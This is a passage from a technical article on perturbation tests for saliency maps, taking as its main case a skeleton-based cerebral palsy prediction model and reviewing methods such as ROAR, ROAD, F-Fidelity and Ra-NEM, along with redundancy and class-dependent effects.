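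The same figures suggest a possible difference between the two legs. Slowing the right leg and hip changed the log-odds by 1.6, while slowing everything except the arms and right leg, which includes the whole left leg, changed them by only 0.95. The network may respond more strongly to the right leg, or the right leg may have received a stronger edit, since each segment has its own scaling factor. Running the test on mirror-image copies of the windows would help to distinguish these explanations. The cause would be in the recordings or the edit if the stronger effect moved to the left leg along with the recorded movement, and in the network if it stayed on the right.

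### The published interpretation

Pellano and colleagues conclude that the analysis "effectively reveals how the CP prediction model makes decisions". This is fair for speed, because the edits show directly that the predicted risk responds to how fast the limbs move. They also acknowledge that altering the head did not substantially change the risk, and suggest that their edits may not capture the complexity of head movements or that the model may be "inherently biased toward limb dynamics".

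If the model mostly responds to the limbs, a map that ranks the head first is at best misleading about the infant's movement. The researchers do not draw this conclusion. They recommend better ways to perturb the head because both maps highlight it. That is a sensible next experiment, but their reasoning assumes the maps are correct, when the result was supposed to test them. A large effect from perturbing the head would have supported the maps, so a small effect should count against them until a better perturbation shows otherwise. The agreement between the maps adds little support because CAM and Grad-CAM are practically the same calculation in some of the ensemble's networks.

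The largest changes came from altering the limbs in high-risk windows, where the maps had marked the head, not the limbs, as significant. *Opening the Black Box*, the summary of Pellano's thesis, omits this difficulty and describes the finding about limb speed as the result of altering joints that the maps had marked as significant. That description is accurate for the arms and right leg in low-risk windows.

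### Why altering the head had so little effect

The simplest explanation is that the maps are wrong about the head, perhaps because they score it high in every window or because they describe only the raw score for cerebral palsy. But several other explanations could account for some or all of the failure.

A predicted risk of 0.89 cannot rise much, which makes slowing the limbs look less important than it may be. This limit does not explain why the maps failed, because speeding up the head could have lowered the risk, as speeding up the limbs did, but it hardly changed the risk. The limit also does not fully explain the small effect of slowing the limbs, which is only +0.35 to +0.5 even in log-odds. Perhaps the limbs in these windows were already moving so little that slowing them changed few of the inputs.

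The CAM test in high-risk windows compared five head joints with 14 others. If every joint had the same influence and the effects added up in log-odds, the head joints would produce 5/14 of the change that the others did. Speeding them up would then have lowered the risk from 0.89 to between 0.67 and 0.76. The actual effect was minimal, so the difference in group size can explain only part of the gap between the two groups. Perturbing random groups of five joints would settle this without assuming that the effects add up.

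An infant lying on its back moves its head much less than its limbs, so the same speed multiplier changes the head's speed much less. Suppose a wrist moves at 20 units per second and the nose at 2. At five times the speed, the wrist gains 80 units per second and the nose only 8. The software used the same multipliers for both, and this difference in edit size seems quite likely to explain part of the limbs' larger effect. To test this, the researchers could speed up the limbs by only as many units per second as the head gained. If the limbs still had the larger effect, the size of the edit would not be the reason.

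The largest effects came from speeding up the limbs, sometimes perhaps to speeds that no infant reaches. The network may give such movement a low risk because its training data contained nothing like it. This would exaggerate the effect of the limbs, but it would not show that the head matters. Even when the software slowed the joints, which avoids impossible speeds, the limbs had a larger effect than the head. The runs with multipliers of 1 and 2 are therefore the most informative. If the limbs have a clear effect in those runs and the head has none, extreme speeds are not the main cause of the difference.

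The network also receives the position of each joint, so the head may matter because of where it is. If an infant keeps its head turned to the right for the whole window, the head's speed and changes in angle are close to zero, and multiplying either by 5 leaves the head where it was. Scaling the range of head movement in the angle test left the median between 0.89 and 0.90, which is some evidence that this range doesn't matter but almost no evidence about a fixed posture. The researchers could test posture by turning the head towards the middle by the same angle in every frame. If the predicted risk fell, the maps would have correctly highlighted the head, for a reason the speed test could not detect.

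Because graph convolutions mix the features of connected joints, the head's high score may partly reflect the movement of the limbs. SHAP avoids this problem by scoring the inputs themselves, and it provides some evidence for this explanation. Tempel and colleagues applied it to a related network and the same group of infants. In five windows from one randomly chosen infant with cerebral palsy, the limbs had the most influence and the head, trunk and pelvis had little. In their later comparison, SHAP also ranked points on the limbs highest for one infant with cerebral palsy and one without. These examples come from very few infants and a network with a different design, but like the perturbation results, they suggest that the limbs matter most as inputs.

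Two further experiments would distinguish between most of these explanations. The first would replace the head's movement in a high-risk window with that from a low-risk window, adjusted for the infant's size and joined at the neck. This changes speed, range and posture together, and both movements come from real infants. If the risk falls, the head matters in some way that the earlier edits missed. If it does not, the head's own movement probably has little influence in these windows.

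In that case, the second experiment would show whether the head's score comes from the limbs. In networks with the final layers CAM requires, the raw score is the average of the CAM scores, so researchers can divide any change in the raw score exactly among the joints. They would speed up only the limbs and record how the CAM score changes at each joint, using the difference between the weights for the two classes. Suppose the difference between the two raw class scores falls by 3, and the five head joints account for 2 of that. The head's input has not changed, so those 2 points must come from limb information stored at the head. If the head's scores hardly change, they reflect something other than limb speed, and the map is a poor guide to what causes the network's response to faster limbs.

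For now, probably only the group in Trondheim can run these experiments. DeepInMotion has published its perturbation scripts, but they must run inside the prediction model's folder, and Segado and colleagues note that the full model files are not public. The 2025 study appeared as a preprint and as the third part of Pellano's thesis. As of December 2026, it seems not to have been published in a journal or repeated, although the group's earlier tests of the two maps appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2025. The closest thing to a follow-up is the interface for clinicians by Adde and colleagues.

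### What the results show about limb speed

Although the maps did badly, the edits still provide useful evidence about the model, because the maps only determined which joints the software altered together. Slowing the arms and right leg in low-risk windows raised the predicted risk, and speeding up everything except the head in high-risk windows lowered it. The predicted risk changed in the same directions with Grad-CAM's groups. The model therefore responds to edits that slow or speed up the limbs, even if both maps are wrong.

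It is less clear which property of the movement causes the response. Speeding up a limb also changes how much its speed varies. If a wrist moves at 2, 4 and 6 units per second at different moments, doubling its speed gives 4, 8 and 12. The average rises from 4 to 8, and so does the gap between the slowest and fastest moments. A network would react to this edit whether it responds to the average speed or to the variation in speed. A better test would raise one without changing the other.

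Pellano and colleagues describe velocity as having a dominant influence and angles a more modest one. The results for the low-risk windows fit this description. Slowing CAM's top-k joints changed the log-odds by +2.5, while reducing their angle changes altered them by only about +0.4. The difference is smaller in the high-risk windows, an exception the researchers acknowledge. There, increasing the angle changes of CAM's other joints lowered the risk from 0.89 to about 0.50, a log-odds change of −2.1, compared with −2.7 to −3.8 for velocity. Even this remaining difference may partly reflect the strength of the edits, because the researchers took the scaling factors for velocity and angle from different distributions.

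They also report that combining the two edits slightly amplified the effects, but their figures show little sign of this. Slowing CAM's top-k joints in low-risk windows gave a risk of 0.20 with or without the angle edit. In high-risk windows, speeding up CAM's other joints lowered the risk to 0.15, and increasing their angle changes as well lowered it to between 0.14 and 0.17. If the effects had been additive in log-odds, the combined change would have been about −5.9 and the risk would have fallen to 0.02.

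One possible reason is that both edits change the same property, such as how fast a limb turns, and the network stops responding to further increases once that speed is high enough. The software may also be the cause. If it freezes a sped-up limb when the recorded motion runs out, the limb's angle stays constant for the rest of the window, and the second edit has nothing to enlarge. The researchers could check for this by plotting the edited movement.

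Pellano and colleagues also found that slowing the limbs in low-risk windows did not turn them into high-risk windows, which they took as a sign that the model uses other information besides speed. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because no run slowed all four limbs and nothing else. For instance, CAM's top-k group left out the left leg. But their conclusion is probably right. If the effects of slowing add up as they seem to, slowing the whole body would raise the median only to about 0.4, still far below the 0.89 of the high-risk windows.

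### Limb speed as a possible biomarker

The perturbation test compares each infant's recording only with an edited version of the same recording, so it cannot show whether limb speed is a biomarker. The researchers would have to test that by comparing limb speed in the 557 recordings with the later diagnoses, within each hospital and age group.

Other recent work on infant movement points to variety more than speed. Khatib, Schmidtke and colleagues (2026), in *Infant limb kinematics and muscle force variation during kicking*, attached motion sensors to infants up to three months old and analysed 109 kicks from 26 of them. They compared the variation in each infant's kicks with a clinical score of general movements, where lower scores indicate a higher risk of cerebral palsy. Infants whose hip and knee movements varied more from kick to kick tended to have higher scores.

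This result provides little evidence about speed, because Khatib and colleagues stretched or compressed every kick to 101 points before comparing the kicks' shapes. A slow kick and a fast kick with the same shape would then have identical joint angles. The researchers' measurements also distinguished normal movements from a "poor repertoire", meaning monotonous movements, with 85% accuracy. Always guessing "poor repertoire" would have been right for 16 of the 26 infants, or 62%. The 85% is probably too high, because the researchers chose movement measures that correlated with the clinical score in the same 26 infants. They did not follow the infants to a diagnosis, and most of the infants were younger than those in the data of Groos and colleagues.

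Clinicians also have reason not to treat fast movement as reassuring, because some infants make exaggerated fidgety movements that are too large and too fast. Groos and colleagues excluded these infants from the observers' results because their outcomes are unpredictable, but still ran the model on them. The model classified all four such infants in the test sample as not having cerebral palsy, although one did. A model that lowers the predicted risk when limbs move faster would be expected to do this, but four infants are too few to establish a pattern, and the model also missed five infants with cerebral palsy who did not make exaggerated fidgety movements.

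## Unrealistic inputs and the choice of perturbation

A prediction can change because an edit removed information the network was using, or because the edited input is unlike anything in the training data. If speeding up an infant's arm movements in the input lowers the predicted risk, the size of the drop alone does not show which cause was responsible.

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues objected that in perturbation tests on images, blacking out the top-ranked pixels may lower a network's accuracy simply because the network never trained on images with blacked-out regions. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) restated the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argued that, for a given trained network, the altered features certainly caused the change in prediction, because the tester changed nothing else. But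 training only shapes a network's responses to inputs like its training data, they argued, and its responses to other inputs depend much more on chance factors such as the random starting values of its weights.

Their example is a network trained to classify the sentiment of single words. A tester replaces each word with a mask symbol and records how much the prediction changes. The symbol never appeared in training, so the network's output for it is close to arbitrary, yet every score in the test depends on that output.

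This argument suggests an easy check for the cerebral palsy model. If the response to an edited window depends on chance details of training, the ensemble's 70 networks should disagree about that window more than they did about the original. Pellano and colleagues already used the spread of the 70 predictions to select windows, so they could compare the spread before and after each edit. A much wider spread after the edit would be a warning, but a narrow spread would be only mildly reassuring, because networks trained on largely the same infants may share the same mistaken response.

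### When the replacement is itself evidence

An edit can mislead even if the result is a perfectly ordinary input, because the new value may mean something to the network. Suppose the log-odds of the predicted risk are 3 − 2w − k, where w is the speed of the wrist and k the speed of the knee (the numbers are invented). An infant with w = 1 and k = 3 has log-odds of −2, a risk of 0.12. The tester can alter each joint in several ways:

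| New speed | Risk, wrist altered | Risk, knee altered | Larger change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.73 | Knee |
| Average of all infants (wrist 2, knee 3) | 0.02 | 0.12 | Wrist |
| One unit faster | 0.02 | 0.05 | Wrist |

Setting a joint's speed to zero gives this network the strongest possible evidence of cerebral palsy, so zero is not a neutral way to delete a speed. When the average speed is used instead, the knee seems to have no influence, because this infant's knee happens to move at the average speed. These results correctly describe what would happen if the joint stood still, moved like an average infant's or moved slightly faster. A map that ranks the joints correctly for one of these changes can rank them wrongly for another.

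Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. Methods that take the size of the input into account, such as gradient times input, get the best deletion scores when the tester replaces features with zeros, while methods that use the gradient alone get the best scores when the tester adds uniform noise. They also compared more than 15 saliency methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that the deletion ranking varied widely with the replacement. Even when an image contained only the replacement, the network usually predicted some class with confidence, so the replacement was rarely neutral.

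The insertion ranking was more stable, but perhaps only because the score mostly rewards maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the replacement, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data.

A larger response is not necessarily better evidence either. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) splits a network's response to a perturbation into those three parts. On one image dataset, revealing images in nested patches raised the total response by roughly 80%, but most of the increase came from contradiction and fragility.

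### Four replacements on breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much the replacement can matter in medical imaging. The researchers used 1,022 MRI samples, each of one breast, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to combine information from them. It classified 57% of the 116 test samples correctly.

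They then computed maps with seven methods and deleted the highest-ranked patches first, in steps of 5%. They tried four kinds of deletion. Black and white masking set a patch to 10 standard deviations below or above the mean intensity, outside the range of any test image. Minimum-intensity masking set it to the darkest value in the same image. Attention masking left the pixels unchanged and made the transformer ignore the patch.

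The scores below are areas under the confidence curve for some of the methods that explain a particular class. Lower is better:

| Map | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
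| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beats random deletion by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.008 with black masking. Grad-CAM's score is nearly the same in both cases, and the gap shrinks because random deletion does far more damage when the deleted patches are black. This suggests that a few extreme patches ruin the prediction wherever they are.

A simple calculation supports this. If the network gave the same three probabilities for every image, its average confidence over the three classes would be 1/3, or 0.333, because the probabilities add up to 1. With black masking, every method scores between 0.346 and 0.358, so the network's output probably stops depending on the image almost as soon as masking begins. After that, no map can do much better than another.

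Attention masking makes the network ignore patches without introducing foreign values, and its confidence falls only gradually when the ignored patches are random. The researchers considered this the most principled option and used it for their remaining tests. This is reasonable, but the wider gaps between methods do not prove that the scores are more accurate. The paper does not describe training the network with missing patches, so masked inputs may also be unfamiliar to it.

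The paper emphasises that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement. The order of the top two does change, but they never differ by more than 0.010, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. The paper also gives two different attention-masking scores for one version of another method, GMAR (0.412 and 0.445), so its smaller differences deserve caution. The change for HiResCAM is more important. It scores slightly worse than random with black masking and clearly better with attention masking, so a tester who tried only black patches could have dismissed a map that contained real information. (HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover this kind of network, so its defeat by Grad-CAM is no contradiction.)

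Grad-CAM also had an unfair advantage over maps of raw attention weights, because it is computed for the class whose confidence the test measures, whereas an attention map is the same for every class. To compare them on equal terms, the researchers averaged each class-specific map over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that positive and negative contributions would not cancel. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, while the attention weights of the last layer scored 0.407. HiResCAM and Grad-SAM hardly changed. Most of Grad-CAM's lead in this study therefore came from information about the class. An explanation of one class should use that information, but it makes a direct comparison with attention maps misleading.

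### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy along with their objection. Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), makes the altered images familiar:

1. Compute a map for every image, including the training images.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in every image.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy counts in the map's favour.

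However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a newly trained network, not the original one. It can therefore show whether the remaining pixels contain enough information to learn the task, but not whether the original network used the removed pixels. ROAR also requires training a new network for every saliency method and every share of pixels removed.

Many popular saliency methods did no better than random on ROAR. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025) reproduced this result for three gradient-based methods and attributed much of it to the test itself. One of its arguments concerns negative scores. Suppose a network classifies photographs of ships and ducks, and water is stronger evidence for a ship. A correct map gives water a positive score in a ship photograph and a negative score in a duck photograph. Removing the top-ranked pixels then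 deletes the water from the ship photographs but not the duck photographs, so water identifies a duck with certainty in the altered data. The retrained network stays accurate, and both maps score poorly on ROAR even though they were correct.

Cai and colleagues' alternative keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so high accuracy is evidence for the map. It also retrains only the original network's final classification layer, so the tested network stays much closer to the one the map explains than it would with full retraining. With a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training rounds, this method is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

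On three small image datasets, the versions of the test that keep the top pixels rank Integrated Gradients first. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank reference input to the real one. The researchers count the result as support for their test because theory favours Integrated Gradients. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since a faithfulness test is meant to check whether a method works as it should in theory. On one large transformer, Integrated Gradients did no better than random.

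### Filling the gap less visibly

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) exposed another weakness of retraining. Suppose, for example, that a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the tester blacks it out. A retrained network can then work out the answer from the position of the black patch.

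Rong and colleagues measured this leak on real images by training a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on a ten-class dataset, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their own method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, counting direct neighbours twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. If several neighbouring pixels are missing, it solves for all of them together. The researchers ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed replacement colour and retraining, and 0.61 with the averaged pixels. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, so the researchers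 dropped retraining, which cut the computing time to less than 1% of ROAR's.

Consistent rankings can still be wrong, and later work suggests that subtle replacements can leave too much information in the image. Picard and colleagues found that the existing replacements they tested either removed little information or pushed the image far from the training data. Replacing pixels with an average of their neighbours is hard to notice partly because it keeps the local colour, which the network may be using. Cai and colleagues add that many maps define importance relative to a particular reference, such as a black image. Filling the gaps with something else then tests a different kind of importance from the one the map was computed to show.

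A removed joint in a skeleton is also harder to fill in than a removed pixel in a photograph. A pixel has eight neighbours to estimate it from, but a wrist's only neighbour is the elbow, and the elbow's position doesn't determine the direction of the forearm.

A generative model could produce a more realistic replacement, but Picard and colleagues describe how this can fail. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, a good map highlights the snow. The tester deletes the snow, and the generator fills the gap with more snow, based on the rest of the picture. The prediction does not change, so the correct map fails the test. The same could happen with an infant whose limbs all move slowly, because a generator replacing the arms might infer slow arms from the slow legs.

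*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) nevertheless regenerates the input instead of retraining the network. As a control, it deletes the same number of randomly chosen elements. This is sensible because any side effect of regeneration that does not depend on which elements are deleted should appear in both results.

### Training on perturbed inputs

Another approach is to train the model on altered inputs before computing any maps, so that those inputs resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy that had the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) used a similar procedure and reported no loss on 16 datasets.

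This is probably the cleanest remedy for a network that is still in development, because the tested network and the deployed network are the same. For an existing network, it produces a new network that may use different features. In the cerebral palsy case, researchers would have to retrain all 70 networks on skeletons with missing joints and validate the ensemble again. The test sample has only 21 affected infants, so one more missed case would lower the sensitivity by 4.8 percentage points, and researchers could not detect a loss as small as 0.7 points.

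In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) left the original network unchanged and fine-tuned a copy on inputs with random parts removed, up to a set limit. During the test, they removed a random selection of the top-ranked features, within the same limit, so the copy only received the kind of input it was fine-tuned on. The same copy can be used to test every saliency method.

To find out whether the scores could be trusted, the researchers needed maps whose correct order they knew. They took Grad-CAM maps and replaced growing shares of them with noise, on the assumption that more noise makes a map worse. The table shows how well each test recovered that order when it removed the most relevant pixels first. Here 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse:

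| Test | CIFAR-100 images | Tiny ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, original network | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked the noisier maps as better, so a bad score can come from the test rather than the map. The problem was milder for movement data. On body-worn sensor recordings of eight everyday activities, all four tests recovered the correct order when the researchers combined the results for all shares removed. This is encouraging for skeleton data, but the network was not a graph network and the maps came from Integrated Gradients.

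F-Fidelity has a limitation that Hase and colleagues had already pointed out for separate evaluation networks. A map could be faithful to the original network but score badly because the copy has learned to rely on something else. The experiment with noisy maps cannot reveal this, because it only tests whether adding noise to a map lowers its score.

### Realistic edits

Scaling the speed or angles of limbs requires neither retraining nor made-up replacement values, and at mild settings the result resembles a movement that an infant could make. However, the test is narrower because the network can still use the joint's position.

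Realism also depends on the settings. The speed multipliers went up to five, and nobody has reported how far the resulting windows lie from the training data. Picard and colleagues measured this for images by using the values in the network's second-to-last layer to compute the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image. The researchers could compute the same distance for the cerebral palsy model's edited and unedited test windows, and discard any multiplier whose distances regularly exceed the usual range for unedited windows. This would not catch every impossible movement, because the network may produce nearly the same internal values for an impossible movement and an ordinary one.

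### Maps optimised for the score

The remedies so far try to make the score a better measure of faithfulness. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) instead optimizes the score directly, training a network to produce maps with the best possible insertion and deletion curves. The method, Ra-NEM, takes the internal values of a frozen image classifier and outputs an importance score for each pixel. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the others with zeros, blur or noise, and rewards the network if the classifier still gives a high probability to its original class.

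The researchers trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 photographs and tested it on another 1,000. The scores below are the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. RISE is a slower method that covers random parts of an image, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
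| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |

Ra-NEM had the best average and came first on every classifier except VGG16, where it came fifth. The researchers suggest that it sometimes misses the right area because it predicts each map in one pass, without testing alterations of the image. It takes only about 0.004 seconds per map.

Møller and colleagues openly assume that a good insertion and deletion score is worth having. They acknowledge that the score depends on the replacement, but respond that Ra-NEM was trained with three replacements and kept its lead under each of them on ConvNeXt. Because training and testing used the same three kinds of replacement, this result does not show how the maps would do under an unfamiliar one. Randomising the classifier's weights changed the maps, which is better evidence that they depend on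 the classifier, but it does not show that they describe how the classifier reached its original prediction.

### The same output by another route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, investigated that gap by searching directly for the pixel ranking with the best insertion score for each photograph. They used 3,000 photographs for each of two classifiers. The optimised maps scored 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM, and 0.729 on VGG16, compared with 0.453 for Grad-CAM.

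The researchers then tested whether the classifier was still using the features behind its original prediction:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and switch off channels in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the predicted class's probability most.
2. Stop when the probability has fallen to half. The channels switched off so far are the ones that supported the prediction.
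3. Repeat the insertion test with those channels switched off throughout.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the old one.

If the inserted pixels work through the original features, much of the score should disappear when the channels carrying those features are switched off. For Grad-CAM, 43% of the score remained on ResNet50 and 39% on VGG16, compared with 82% and 79% for the optimised maps. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 left about 99% of the score for every method, so the number of channels does not explain the drop. The pixels selected by the optimised maps produced the right output largely through other channels, which Zhang and McMillan call "pathway rerouting".

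In a further experiment, the researchers started from a completely black image and optimised a map towards each of 999 classes in turn. ResNet50 predicted the requested class 97.1% of the time. The black image contains no evidence for any of these classes, but the method blends the image with a reference colour wherever the map's values are low, so the map itself can create a pattern that the classifier recognises.

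The researchers could largely prevent this by blocking any search step that moved the classifier's internal values further from those for the intact photograph. With the strictest version of this rule, black images produced the requested class only 0.1% of the time on ResNet50, and the share of the insertion score that survived fell to 42%. The insertion score itself fell to 0.590, only slightly above Grad-CAM's, so most of the original advantage came from rerouting.

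Switching off channels can put the network in an internal state that never occurs in normal use, so the channel test has a version of the problem it is meant to detect. It also separated the methods poorly on a vision transformer, where the researchers had to hide image patches instead of channels. They did not test whether ROAD's replacements or other realistic perturbations would make rerouting harder. The black-image result, which does not depend on switching anything off, is the stronger evidence that a high insertion score can be meaningless.

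A perturbation score is not independent evidence of faithfulness if the map was optimised for that score. The unrestricted maps had worse deletion scores than Grad-CAM (0.207 against 0.139 on ResNet50, where lower is better), which was one warning sign. Ra-NEM trains on both curves, so a similar fault might not show up in its scores, and Møller and colleagues report no test of the classifier's internal channels.

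CAM and Grad-CAM do not optimise the perturbation score, so a good score is more informative for them than for a map trained to achieve it. But trying several layers or versions of Grad-CAM and reporting the one that scores best can introduce a weaker form of the problem. For the cerebral palsy model, researchers could guard against this by using one kind of edit, such as slowing, to choose the layer or version on the development infants, and then testing it on other infants with a different kind of edit, such as a change of posture.

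## Redundant features, class effects and conflicting measures

A perturbation test can mislead even if every altered input is realistic, because removing a feature the network uses may barely change its output.

### Redundancy and interactions

Suppose a network's output is max(a, b), the larger of two inputs, and both inputs equal 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is still 1. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. A tester who zeroed one input at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

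*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a similar network, whose output stops rising once the sum of two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, either one alone is enough to keep the output at its maximum, and the gradient is zero as well. A map based on input gradients would therefore wrongly give both inputs a score of zero, and a test that altered them one at a time would seem to confirm it.

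Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that each cause can play a role even though the outcome would have been the same without it, and calls such redundancy ubiquitous in neural networks. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the definition of causation behind these tests, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have occurred without it. Experiments built on that definition systematically miss duplicate causes.

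When features are partly redundant, removing them one at a time hides part of their effect. *TempShap* (2026) reports a test with eight features, two of which were equally noisy copies of the signal to be predicted. Together, the two single removals accounted for only about half of what the model lost when both copies were missing.

Many features in skeleton data nearly duplicate each other, since a wrist usually moves when the elbow does. The cerebral palsy model also receives the same information twice, because its software calculates velocities from positions. If researchers scaled only the velocity input and the predicted risk stayed the same, the model might still be using speed, which it could compute from successive positions.

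Researchers disagree about what a correct map of redundant features looks like. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) uses images with two patches, either of which is enough for the same prediction, and its standard is that a good map should highlight both. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) gradually turns one feature into a copy of another, and its standard is that the redundant feature's score should fall to zero. Both standards are defensible, but a map that highlights both patches shows what the network can respond to, and a score of zero shows what it could do without.

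Interactions cause a different problem, because the effect of one joint then depends on another. Compare two invented networks in which slow movement of the wrist and ankle raises the log-odds of the predicted risk by 4. In one network, either slow joint is enough to produce the whole rise. In the other, both joints must be slow. An infant with a slow wrist and a slow ankle would give these results:

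| Edit | Either is enough | Both must be slow |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the wrist | 0 | −4 |
| Speed up the ankle | 0 | −4 |
| Speed up both | −4 | −4 |

The effects of the single edits add up to 0 for one network and −8 for the other, although making both edits together has an effect of −4 in each. SHAP gives each joint a score of 2 in both networks because it averages over the orders in which the joints could become slow. Its scores add up correctly, but they don't show that the two networks respond differently to the same single edit.

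This can also change how features are ranked. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a lending model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries add 3 and 2.5, each on its own. A form of SHAP assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, which ranks them below the other two factors. But correcting either one would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting missed payments or inquiries would.

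Interactions also make the result depend on the infant. In the network that requires both joints to be slow, speeding up the wrist has a large effect if the infant's ankle is slow, but no effect if the ankle already moves fast.

If altering a joint changes nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network does not use it. The evidence is stronger if altering the joint still makes no difference when the tester alters other joints too. The 19 joints of the cerebral palsy model form a manageable 171 pairs, but 524,287 possible groups. Altering joints in groups helps only if the joints that carry the same information are in the same group. If either wrist can supply the same information, but a map ranks the left wrist high and the right wrist low, then altering the top-k joints leaves the right wrist intact, and altering all the other joints leaves the left wrist intact.

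### Edits that push towards one class

When a replacement value is itself evidence for one class, as zero speed was for cerebral palsy in the earlier invented example, the edit may change a low-risk prediction but only reinforces a high-risk one, however accurate the map is. In the actual study, slowing limb movement similarly had a much larger effect in low-risk windows than in high-risk ones.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such effects are. The researchers trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks on each of four public datasets: FordA, FordB and Wafer, which have two classes, and ElectricDevices, which has seven. They computed maps with five methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and feature occlusion, which scores each part of the input by covering it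 up. They did not test CAM or Grad-CAM.

They then altered up to half of each recording, in steps of 2%, in six ways. They replaced values with zero, the average of the preceding stretch, or one of two kinds of random noise, or they flipped the values around zero or the maximum. In a further experiment, they used constants from −2 to 2. The datasets are standardised, so zero is the average.

The researchers used the degradation score, the area between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant points first. To penalise differences between two classes, they subtracted half the gap between the class scores:

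adjusted score = average score − ½ × |score in class 1 − score in class 0|

If a map scores 1 in one class and 0 in the other, the average is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 0. When both classes have the same number of samples, the adjusted score is simply the score of the worse class. The researchers drew 300 recordings per class, so the better class's score also follows from their published averages. The table shows the highest average score for each dataset, which came from feature occlusion every time:

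| Dataset and network | Replacement | Average | Adjusted | Better class (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | Zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | Normally distributed noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.338 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Local average | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.620 |
| ElectricDevices, InceptionTime | Local average | 0.290 | 0.229 | – |

On each of the three two-class datasets, nearly all of the good result came from one class. In the other class, perturbing the most relevant points first had almost the same effect as perturbing the least relevant points first. ElectricDevices seems less affected, but its penalty averages the gaps between 21 pairs of classes, so one unresponsive class has less influence on it.

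The replacement value also affected the score. For feature occlusion on FordB with InceptionTime, the adjusted score was 0.039 with a constant of 0.5, 0.015 with zero and −0.076 with −1. The map was the same each time, but with −1 it seemed to rank the points in the wrong order for at least one class.

Baer and colleagues attribute these effects to learned associations between particular values and classes. This is plausible, but their experiments do not rule out another cause, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes for graph networks. A network may predict one class by default and the other only when it finds evidence for it. The default prediction then does not depend on any specific evidence in the input, so removing parts of the input cannot weaken it, whatever replaces them. Testing replacements that resemble each class would help to separate the two explanations.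 A default prediction would persist under all of them unless an edit happened to add evidence for the other class.

Class effects are especially misleading when one class is much larger than the other. In the 2024 test of the cerebral palsy model, 136 of the 160 windows came from infants without the condition. Suppose a map scored 0.4 in one class and 0 in the other. The average over all windows would be 0.34 if the larger class scored 0.4, but 0.06 if the smaller class did. Reporting each class separately, as Pellano and colleagues did for risk groups in their 2025 study, avoids this problem.

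### When the informative time points are known

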